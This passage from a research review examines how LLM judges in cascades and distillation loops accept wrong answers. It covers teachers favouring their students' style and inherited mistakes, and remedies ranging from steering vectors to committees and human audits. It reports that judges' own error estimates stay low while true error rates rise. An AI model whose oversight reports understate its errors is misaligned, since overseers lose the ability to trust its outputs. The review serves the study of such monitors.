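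A stronger judge lowers β. On a harder set of mathematics problems, where the 7-billion-parameter student was wrong 39% of the time, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all the student's answers, which Rajput's team presents as losing the savings that a cascade is meant to provide. But even a perfect judge would have rejected 39%. The figures imply that, out of every 100 answers, GPT-4.1 rejected about 37 wrong ones and 9 right ones. Most of the lost savings were therefore due to the student's mistakes, and only about 4% of the answers that GPT-4.1 accepted would have been wrong.

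Zhou's results suggest that a stronger judge won't always help this much. On easy problems, a judge's own problem-solving ability made little difference to how well it judged. On the hardest problems, ability made little difference until it passed some threshold. Judging improved steadily with ability only on problems of medium difficulty.

### Training on the answers a judge rejects

A cascade produces training data as it runs, because every rejected answer comes with a replacement from a stronger model. Rajput's team tried to improve students with this data in repeated rounds:

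1. The student answers a fresh batch of questions.
2. The judge accepts or rejects each answer.
3. The teacher writes a replacement for each rejected answer.
4. The team retrains the original student on all the replacements collected so far.

The students got worse with training. With a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as judge, the judge's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers (the accepted ones plus the teacher's replacements) stayed near 3%. The true rate varied between 14% and 32% over the rounds, while it stayed near 13% for a student that received no training. The team tried two students and three teachers, including one teacher from the student's own family, and the student got worse in every combination. Continued training eventually broke the students' output format, so nearly all their answers were wrong.

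These training runs used a single random seed, so another run might follow a different path from round to round. The gap between 3% and the true error rate is probably too large for the seed to explain, but part of it comes from how errors were counted. The judge had already accepted every student answer in the delivered set, and the team stored its verdicts for reuse, so only the teacher's replacements could count as errors. The measured rate would therefore have stayed close to 3% whatever happened to the student.

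Rajput's team probably goes too far in saying that the damage doesn't show in any figure computed inside the loop, because a developer would also see how many answers the judge rejected. If β had stayed near one half, the judge would have rejected about as many of the new mistakes as it accepted, and the rejection rate would have risen noticeably. The rate would have stayed flat only if the judge had missed almost all the new mistakes.

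### The predicted error floor

The team also worked out what would happen if this kind of training succeeded. Let q₀ be the student's error rate at the start and β₀ the judge's false acceptance rate. The student's mistakes then fall into two groups. A share q₀(1 − β₀) of all answers are mistakes that the judge rejects, and a share q₀β₀ are mistakes that it accepts. Training corrects only the rejected ones. If it has no other effect, their share shrinks to zero and the student's error rate settles at

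floor = q₀β₀

For the invented student, with an error rate of 0.2 and β of 0.62, the floor is 12.4%. As the rejected mistakes disappear, β rises towards 1, because the only mistakes left are ones that the judge accepts. The judge's reports would look better each round.

Learning to avoid the mistakes the judge rejects may also correct some of those it accepts. If each percentage-point drop in rejected mistakes also removes γ points of accepted mistakes, the floor falls to q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀). With γ = 0.5, the invented student's floor would be 12.4 − 3.8 = 8.6%.

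Since no real student improved, the team tested the prediction on a small artificial problem, in which a simple classifier sorted points into ten classes. The judge accepted any answer for the 70% of points in a fixed region and judged the rest quite well. The rates below are averages over 20 seeds after eight rounds. The first column of figures covers all the student's answers, and the second covers what users would receive after the teacher replaced the rejected ones.

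| Training | Student's errors | Delivered errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| On the teacher's corrections | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| On corrections and accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| On corrections, with a perfect judge | 28.3% | 0% |

q₀β₀ started at 33.4%, and training on corrections reduced delivered errors to 24.9%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.83. Also training on accepted answers as if they were correct left more errors, because some of those answers were wrong. In both cases, the judge's estimate of delivered errors was below 5%.

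The test supports the formula less than it seems to. Rajput's team concedes that a floor was almost bound to appear, because the judge never rejected answers in its blind region, so the student received no corrections there. The first column also shows that the student still had an error rate of 28.3% when a perfect judge chose its training data. The blind region raised the student's own error rate by only 2.1 points. Most of the difference in delivered errors arose because a perfect judge catches every mistake before delivery. In this experiment, the blind region would have done little harm to a developer who used the judge only during training and released the student without live review.

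### When the teacher is also the judge

The formula assumes that errors from the teacher's replacements become negligible. Rajput and colleagues warn that the formula is too optimistic when one model is both teacher and judge, because the training data then includes wrong replacements that the judge would also accept.

Suppose the student has correctly learned that orvexate is taken weekly, but the teacher has learned that it is taken daily. The teacher rejects the student's correct answer, writes "once a day" as the correction and trains the student on it. The review has created an inherited mistake, which the teacher will accept in the next round. The simple form of the formula doesn't account for this, because it only allows the number of accepted mistakes to stay the same or fall. In the invented example, the teacher rejects 40 right answers. If it rejects 15 of them because it has learned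 a different answer, and the student learns all 15 corrections, the next round will begin with 15 new mistakes.

Repeated review by a single model suggests how persistent such errors are. Jin's team had its medical-image models answer, review and revise over five turns. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the reviewer, while the models corrected at most 6%. Song's team trained models on their own filtered mathematics answers and found that the benefit almost vanished after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large sample was less likely to contain a correct one. The team suggests that the models may have discarded rare correct answers because they couldn't recognise them.

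### The missing experiment

The 80% acceptance rate for inherited mistakes in the worked example is a guess. No study appears to have measured how often a teacher model accepts the mistakes its student inherited from it, using independent correct labels and a matched comparison.

The nearest attempt is *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher reviewed a 1.7-billion-parameter student that it was training. The researchers chose 85 wrong solutions to mathematics problems that the teacher could solve at least half the time. They cut each solution short at several points and asked the teacher to list any errors so far, without showing it the correct answer. A third model, which had the correct answer, judged between 73% and 81% of the listed errors to be real.

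Those figures measure how often the teacher's criticisms are justified, not how many wrong solutions it would have approved, which is what β measures. The researchers also excluded another 65 wrong solutions from this test. These were for problems that the teacher usually failed, where inherited mistakes are most likely.

The same study also had the teacher continue a student's solution from partway through. When given most of the solution, the teacher ended with the student's wrong answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% when it started from scratch. A teacher can therefore pick up a student's mistake by reading it, which complicates any search for shared mistakes and is another reason to collect the teacher's own answers first.

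Several studies have part of what is needed. The last column of the table shows whether the judge saw the same mistake from another author.

| Study | Did the judge teach the student? | Independent labels? | Inherited mistakes identified? | Same mistake, other author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues on preference leakage | Yes | For 100 questions | No | No |
| Roytburg and colleagues | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
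| Lu and colleagues | No, but four students shared a teacher | Yes | No | No |
| Rajput and colleagues | Probably, in some training runs | Yes | No | No |
| *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The entry for Rajput's team reflects GPT-4o mini's use as both a judge and one of the teachers, but the team did not trace which of the student's mistakes came from that model.

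A direct test would start by sorting the student's wrong answers into inherited and other mistakes, as in the earlier count. The teacher would then review them one at a time, mixed with right answers. For each inherited mistake, it would also review the same wrong answer written by an unrelated model. An unrelated judge of similar ability would review all of these answers too, to show which mistakes are hard for anybody to catch.

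Suppose the teacher accepts 80% of the inherited mistakes and the unrelated judge accepts 30%. If the teacher still accepts 80% when another model has written the same mistakes, it shares the error and isn't favouring its student. If its rate falls to 50%, then 30 points of the 50-point gap between the judges depend on which model wrote the answer, probably because of the answer's style, and rewriting the answers in a neutral style might remove them. The other 20 points would remain.

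The main practical obstacle is the small number of inherited mistakes. The earlier count found 35 candidates in 1,000 questions, and an acceptance rate of 80% measured on 35 answers has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 inherited mistakes, or roughly 7,000 questions with correct labels. A researcher could get inherited mistakes more easily by planting errors in the teacher before distillation, as Li and Jiang's team did with the shortened lists, and their origin would then be certain. But the teacher may judge a recently planted error differently from one it learned in its original training, so the experiment would need some natural mistakes as well.

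## Choosing judges and auditing their verdicts

Nobody has measured how often a teacher accepts the mistakes its student inherited, so a developer has to reduce the risk without knowing its size, then check what is left. Most published remedies target a judge's preference for a familiar style, and many of these require changing only the prompt or the text under review. Addressing mistakes that the teacher and student share requires outside information.

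### Disguising the author

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises it, small changes of wording should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model picked an option and gave a reason. Llama 3.3 70B then replaced two words in that answer with synonyms, and the model judged the altered answer against another model's.

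The swap helped in the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Mistral Small chose the right answer in 33.5% of them, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2, gpt-oss-20B and GLM-4.5-Air each gained about 3 percentage points. The gains don't seem to come from the swap making the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in 500 examples, and judges' preferences shifted much less when the altered answer came from another model.

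Disguising a judge's own answers can also make it vote less often for the ones that are right. Over all pairs with exactly one right answer, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. There may also have been little favouritism to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched comparison to this experiment, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of the vote, but only 6.5 points of that remained after the control. None remained for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B.

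Mahbub and Feng then disguised the other model's answer more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase it, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the judge's preference for its own answer to fall further, but it rose. They conclude that once the difference in style is gone, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. That is plausible, but a judge may also weaken the argument for an answer it disagrees with when it paraphrases it.

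Another test paired the judge's reasoning with the right option and the other model's reasoning with the judge's wrong option. The three larger judges moved towards the right option, while the two smaller ones moved away from it. Style and belief therefore both affect the vote, and their relative strength depends on the judge.

A developer can change the style of a program and run it to confirm that it behaves the same. After such a change, Llama 3.3 70B chose GPT-3.5's working programs over its own broken ones in 55% of cases, up from 23%. It still recognised its own code in about 14% of those pairs, so weaker recognition probably doesn't explain the gain.

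All these rewrites act on style alone, so they would leave the student's "once a day" where it was.

### Instructions, reasoning and separate criteria

Telling a judge to ignore who wrote a text is easy, but the results vary. In the résumé study, Xu and colleagues tested this instruction and a majority vote that included models less able to recognise their own writing. These measures cut the preference for machine-written over human-written résumés by 17% to 63%. Both versions of a résumé described the same candidate, so the result concerns style, not the detection of mistakes. In two other experiments described below, a warning against self-preference had no effect.

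Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has had equally mixed results. It reduced undeserved votes in Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, but Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval and found ratios of 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with wide and overlapping intervals. Still, reasoning is the only prompt change in this group that could also catch shared mistakes. A judge may find an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, though it can't work out the dose of a drug that way.

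Yang's team proposes having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins most of these five comparisons wins overall. A single attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, is then less likely to raise every mark at once. In four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still tell good answers from clearly worse ones. But LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been only 10% to 19%, depending on how the team calculated the mean.

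This method also acts on style, and its majority vote makes it risky for factual review because only one of the five comparisons is about accuracy. A teacher could correctly mark the student's answer as less accurate for giving a daily dose instead of a weekly one, yet still declare it the winner on relevance, depth and clarity. For medical answers, a developer should let accuracy override the other criteria.

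### Editing the judge's activations

A developer with access to the judge's parameters can change its activations while it judges. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three other models decided which summary was better. In their simpler method, which resembles Ackerman and Panickssery's, they average the judge's activations over comparisons where it wrongly preferred its own summary, and subtract this from the average for its unbiased votes. They then add a small multiple of the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations at one middle layer whenever the model judges.

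The alternative method optimises the vector until it makes the judge choose the other summary in known cases of bias. The team compared both methods with direct preference optimisation, which retrains the judge on examples of good and bad votes. The table shows the share of votes that each method changed, for vectors built from prompts that hid who wrote each summary.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for the other summary |
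|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The first column of figures should be high and the other two low. If a judge had cast 100 votes of each kind, the averaged vector would correct 97 and spoil 110, and the optimised one would correct 97 and spoil 97. Only preference training would make the judge more accurate, correcting 49 and spoiling 19. The averaged vector mostly makes the judge vote against itself. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge this instability and report that a warning in the prompt corrected none of the undeserved votes.

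None of these methods gives the judge any knowledge of the subject. A vector that biased the teacher against text like its own might make it reject the student's daily dose, but it could equally make it reject a correct answer in the same style.

### Correcting votes with human labels

A developer who has some human verdicts can measure how far a judge leans towards one model and correct for it. Li and colleagues compared this approach with several others, using human preferences on pairs of answers that involved GPT-4 and students trained on its outputs, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. One model in each pair is the target, the one the judge may favour. Their measure is

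error bias = (share of the other model's rightful wins that the judge gives to the target) − (share of the target's rightful wins that the judge gives to the other model)

Suppose people prefer the other model's answer to the target model's in 100 pairs, and the target's in another 100. If the judge wrongly picks the target in 30 of the first 100 and wrongly rejects it in 12 of the second 100, the error bias is 18 percentage points.

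| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias separately for each kind of case, using similar pairs that people have already labelled, and adjusts new votes to correct for it. It was the only remedy with a large effect. Applying the same correction to every case made results worse, perhaps because the bias varies a lot from case to case. The table has no margins of error, so the small differences between the other rows may be noise.

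It isn't entirely clear whose advantage these figures measure. The main text describes pairs in which one answer comes from a student of GPT-4, but the appendix describes comparisons between such a student and GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the target. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 points are GPT-4's advantage over its students, which is closer to ordinary self-preference than to preference leakage.

A judge with an error bias near zero can still be inaccurate. Calibration changes how readily a judge votes for a model on a certain kind of question, but it doesn't improve the judge's knowledge. If the labels showed that the teacher accepts too many answers about doses, calibration could make it stricter with all such answers, and it would then reject more correct doses as well as more wrong ones.

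### Why paraphrasing helped on one measure only

Rewriting the students' answers lowered the leakage score in Li's earlier experiment, but here paraphrasing left the error bias slightly higher. The two results are compatible because the leakage score measures only disagreement between judges. When rewriting makes the answers more alike, the judges may agree on the wrong one, which lowers the score without making their verdicts more accurate.

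The human labels may also be less accurate for the paraphrased answers, because people voted on the originals and probably rewarded some of them for being clear or well laid out. If paraphrasing removes those qualities, a judge can assess the paraphrase reasonably and still disagree with the human label.

The choice of paraphraser could matter too. If GPT-4 both rewrote the text and judged it, Mahbub and Feng's experiment suggests there would be no improvement, since the judge's beliefs determine its verdicts when everything is in its own style. The experiments also used different students and possibly a different kind of pair. Nobody has tested which of these explanations is right, but a developer should not take a lower leakage score as evidence of fewer wrong verdicts.

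### Choosing a judge that makes different mistakes

The simplest way to address both problems is to use a judge from another family. It is less likely to favor the student's style, and its training may cover things the teacher's didn't. On code, Pombal and colleagues found that eleven of twelve judges were more lenient with their own family's failures than with unrelated models' failures, although most were less than twice as lenient. But a judge from another developer can still share the student's mistakes, because unrelated models often choose the same wrong option.

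A developer has to test candidate judges, and Yang and colleagues recommend choosing on both accuracy and bias. Thirteen of their twenty models met the 80% accuracy standard on pairs that clearly differed in quality, but only three of those also had a small bias. They measured each model's accuracy on 100 pairs, so a score of 82% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and a repeat of the test could move several models above or below 80%.

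For reviewing a student, a more relevant test is to have each candidate judge answer the questions before it sees any answers. A candidate that gives many of the same wrong answers as the student is a poor choice, even if it shows no bias. The test requires correct labels for a sample of questions, which the developer can reuse for every candidate.

### Committees and dissenting votes

A committee of judges can reduce favouritism because a judge that favours its own text has only one vote, but it can reduce shared mistakes only if enough members don't make them. Pombal's team combined five judges from different families by majority vote. On code, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.18 with the committee, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

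The committee passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. A majority needs three votes, so at least two other judges also had to pass each failure. This suggests subtle bugs and blind spots shared by the judges more than favouritism.

It is less clear which judges to include. Pombal's team analyzed 2,497 possible committees and concluded that judge quality matters most and variety of model families matters less. But the analysis predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their combined vote, and it associates more accurate members with higher self-preference. It therefore doesn't show which committee would work best.

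The voting rule also affects which answers a committee accepts. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote accepts about 22% of the wrong answers and 99% of the right ones. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers these rates to under 3% and 86%. If all three judges have learned the same error, that orvexate is a daily drug, the student's wrong dose passes under both rules.

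Rajput and colleagues tested the stricter rule in their artificial classification problem. With four judges whose blind regions were independent, the errors delivered to users fell from 25% to 14%, but every answer required four judge calls. The simulation favours this rule because the teacher always replaces a rejected answer with a right one, so extra rejections do no harm. Real judges' blind spots also overlap much more than those in the simulation.

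Disagreement between judges is useful. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they dropped the criteria on which judges disagreed. Dropping them may improve a benchmark, but someone reviewing a student model should send cases where judges disagree to a person. If one judge in five correctly identifies orvexate as weekly, its dissent may be the only sign of an error.

### Programs and reference texts

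When a program can check an answer, the developer should run the program instead of asking a judge to predict the result, as GPT-5 had to do on LiveCodeBench. For everything the program checks, this removes both the judge's preference for a style and its tendency to accept mistakes it shares with the model being judged.

A judge that checks facts relies less on its own memory if its prompt includes a reliable source. For example, a teacher model can compare the drug dose in its student's answer with the prescribing sheet. But the judge may still not follow the source. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, the judges had the whole passage in their prompts, and Mistral Small still chose its own wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of the pairs.

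Finding a dose on a prescribing sheet should be easier than answering those questions, which required inferences from a long story. A developer can simplify the task further by giving the judge only the relevant lines and asking it to copy out the dose and frequency. A program can then compare what the judge copied with the student's answer, which gives the judge little opportunity to favor its own answer.

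### Auditing the accepted answers

Some wrong answers will probably remain after all these measures, and the judge can't be used to count them. Rajput and colleagues recommend regular audits in which somebody checks a small sample against correct labels. An audit measures the combined effect of the judge's bias and mistakes, including mistakes nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't remove them.

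1. Decide what the audit covers: one student, one judge with fixed instructions, and one kind of question. Set the highest acceptable error rate before seeing any results.
2. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted.
3. Label each answer with a program or a qualified person. A person should have access to a reliable source but not to the judge's verdict or reasons.
4. Count the wrong answers and compute an interval for the error rate.
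5. Repeat the audit whenever the student, the judge or the instructions change.

For a sample of n answers with k wrong, the Wilson interval, which Rajput's team also uses, is

centre = (k/n + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √[ (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/4n² ]

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The invented student's teacher accepted 80% of its inherited mistakes, so 14% of the accepted answers were wrong. A typical audit of 300 accepted answers would find 42 wrong ones. The interval would have a centre of 14.5% and a half-width of 3.9 points, so it would run from about 10.5% to 18.4%. If the developer had set a limit of 5%, the student would clearly fail, even though the teacher had approved every answer in the sample.

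The false acceptance rate, β, also depends on the mistakes that the teacher rejected, which this audit leaves out. Suppose the developer also labels all 116 rejected answers and finds 76 wrong. The interval implies that between about 93 and 163 of the 884 accepted answers are wrong. The teacher therefore accepted between 93 of 169 and 163 of 239 mistakes, so β lies between about 0.55 and 0.68. The teacher also wrongly rejected 40 correct answers.

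Suppose an audit of 300 answers finds none wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Even a rate of 1% would leave 100 wrong answers among 10,000. When an audit of n answers finds no errors, the upper bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no errors.

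An audit can also miss a dangerous mistake on a rare topic. If one accepted answer in 1,000 concerns orvexate, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one. A developer who worries about doses should audit answers about doses and report the result separately, because adding extra dose questions to the general sample would distort its error rate.

Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the answers on which the judge is least confident. This may find more ordinary mistakes, but a teacher may be quite confident in a wrong dose it has learned. Auditors will probably find more inherited mistakes by checking answers on which an unrelated model disagrees with the teacher. This targeted search can supplement the random sample but can't replace it, because the interval has to come from a random sample.

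The labels have to be more accurate than the judge's verdicts. If the labeller misses a third of the mistakes, finding none in 300 answers supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of mistakes. The teacher is therefore unsuitable as the labeller. Yang and colleagues price human labels by assuming three people per answer, two to three minutes each, and $25 an hour. On those assumptions, labelling 300 answers would cost $750 to $1,125, and pharmacists would cost more.

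Audits can also supply training data, although the evidence for this use is weaker. In Rajput's simulation, checking 40% of the items and training the student on the mistakes found reduced delivered errors only from 25% to 22%. This may be because the student had limited room to improve, since it still made many errors when a perfect judge chose its training data. The team instead attributes the small gain to most audits falling where the judge could already detect mistakes. That is less likely because the blind region covered 70% of the points, so most random audits should have fallen inside it. A developer who also withheld every wrong answer found by the audits would immediately remove about two-fifths of the delivered errors.

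### What a reviewer may conclude

The conclusion depends first on the labels, then on the judge. In the table, a "related judge" is the student's teacher or a model from the teacher's family.

| Correct labels | Judge | What the reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| For every answer, from a program or answer key | Related or unrelated | The accepted answers are right as far as the check reaches. The judge's verdict matters only for what the check leaves out, such as tone. |
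| For a random sample of accepted answers | Related | The error rate among accepted answers probably lies within the interval, for this student and this kind of question. Rare topics remain uncertain. |
| For a random sample of accepted answers | Unrelated | The same. The judge's independence adds nothing to the interval, but the audit shows whether this judge lets fewer mistakes through than the teacher does. |
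| Only for another student's answers | Related | Very little about inherited mistakes. The measured β may be much too low for the teacher's own student. |
| Only for another student's answers | Unrelated | A rough estimate of β, if the two students are about equally capable. |
| None | Related | The answers are acceptable to the teacher. It has probably caught some careless slips, but most inherited mistakes may remain, and a higher mark than a rival's may reflect style. |
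| None | Unrelated | The ranking is less likely to favour the student's style, and the judge may have caught some inherited mistakes. The error rate is unknown. |
| None | Committee from several families | Any dissent is a reason to check the answer. Unanimous approval is better evidence than the teacher's alone, but the judges may share the mistake. |
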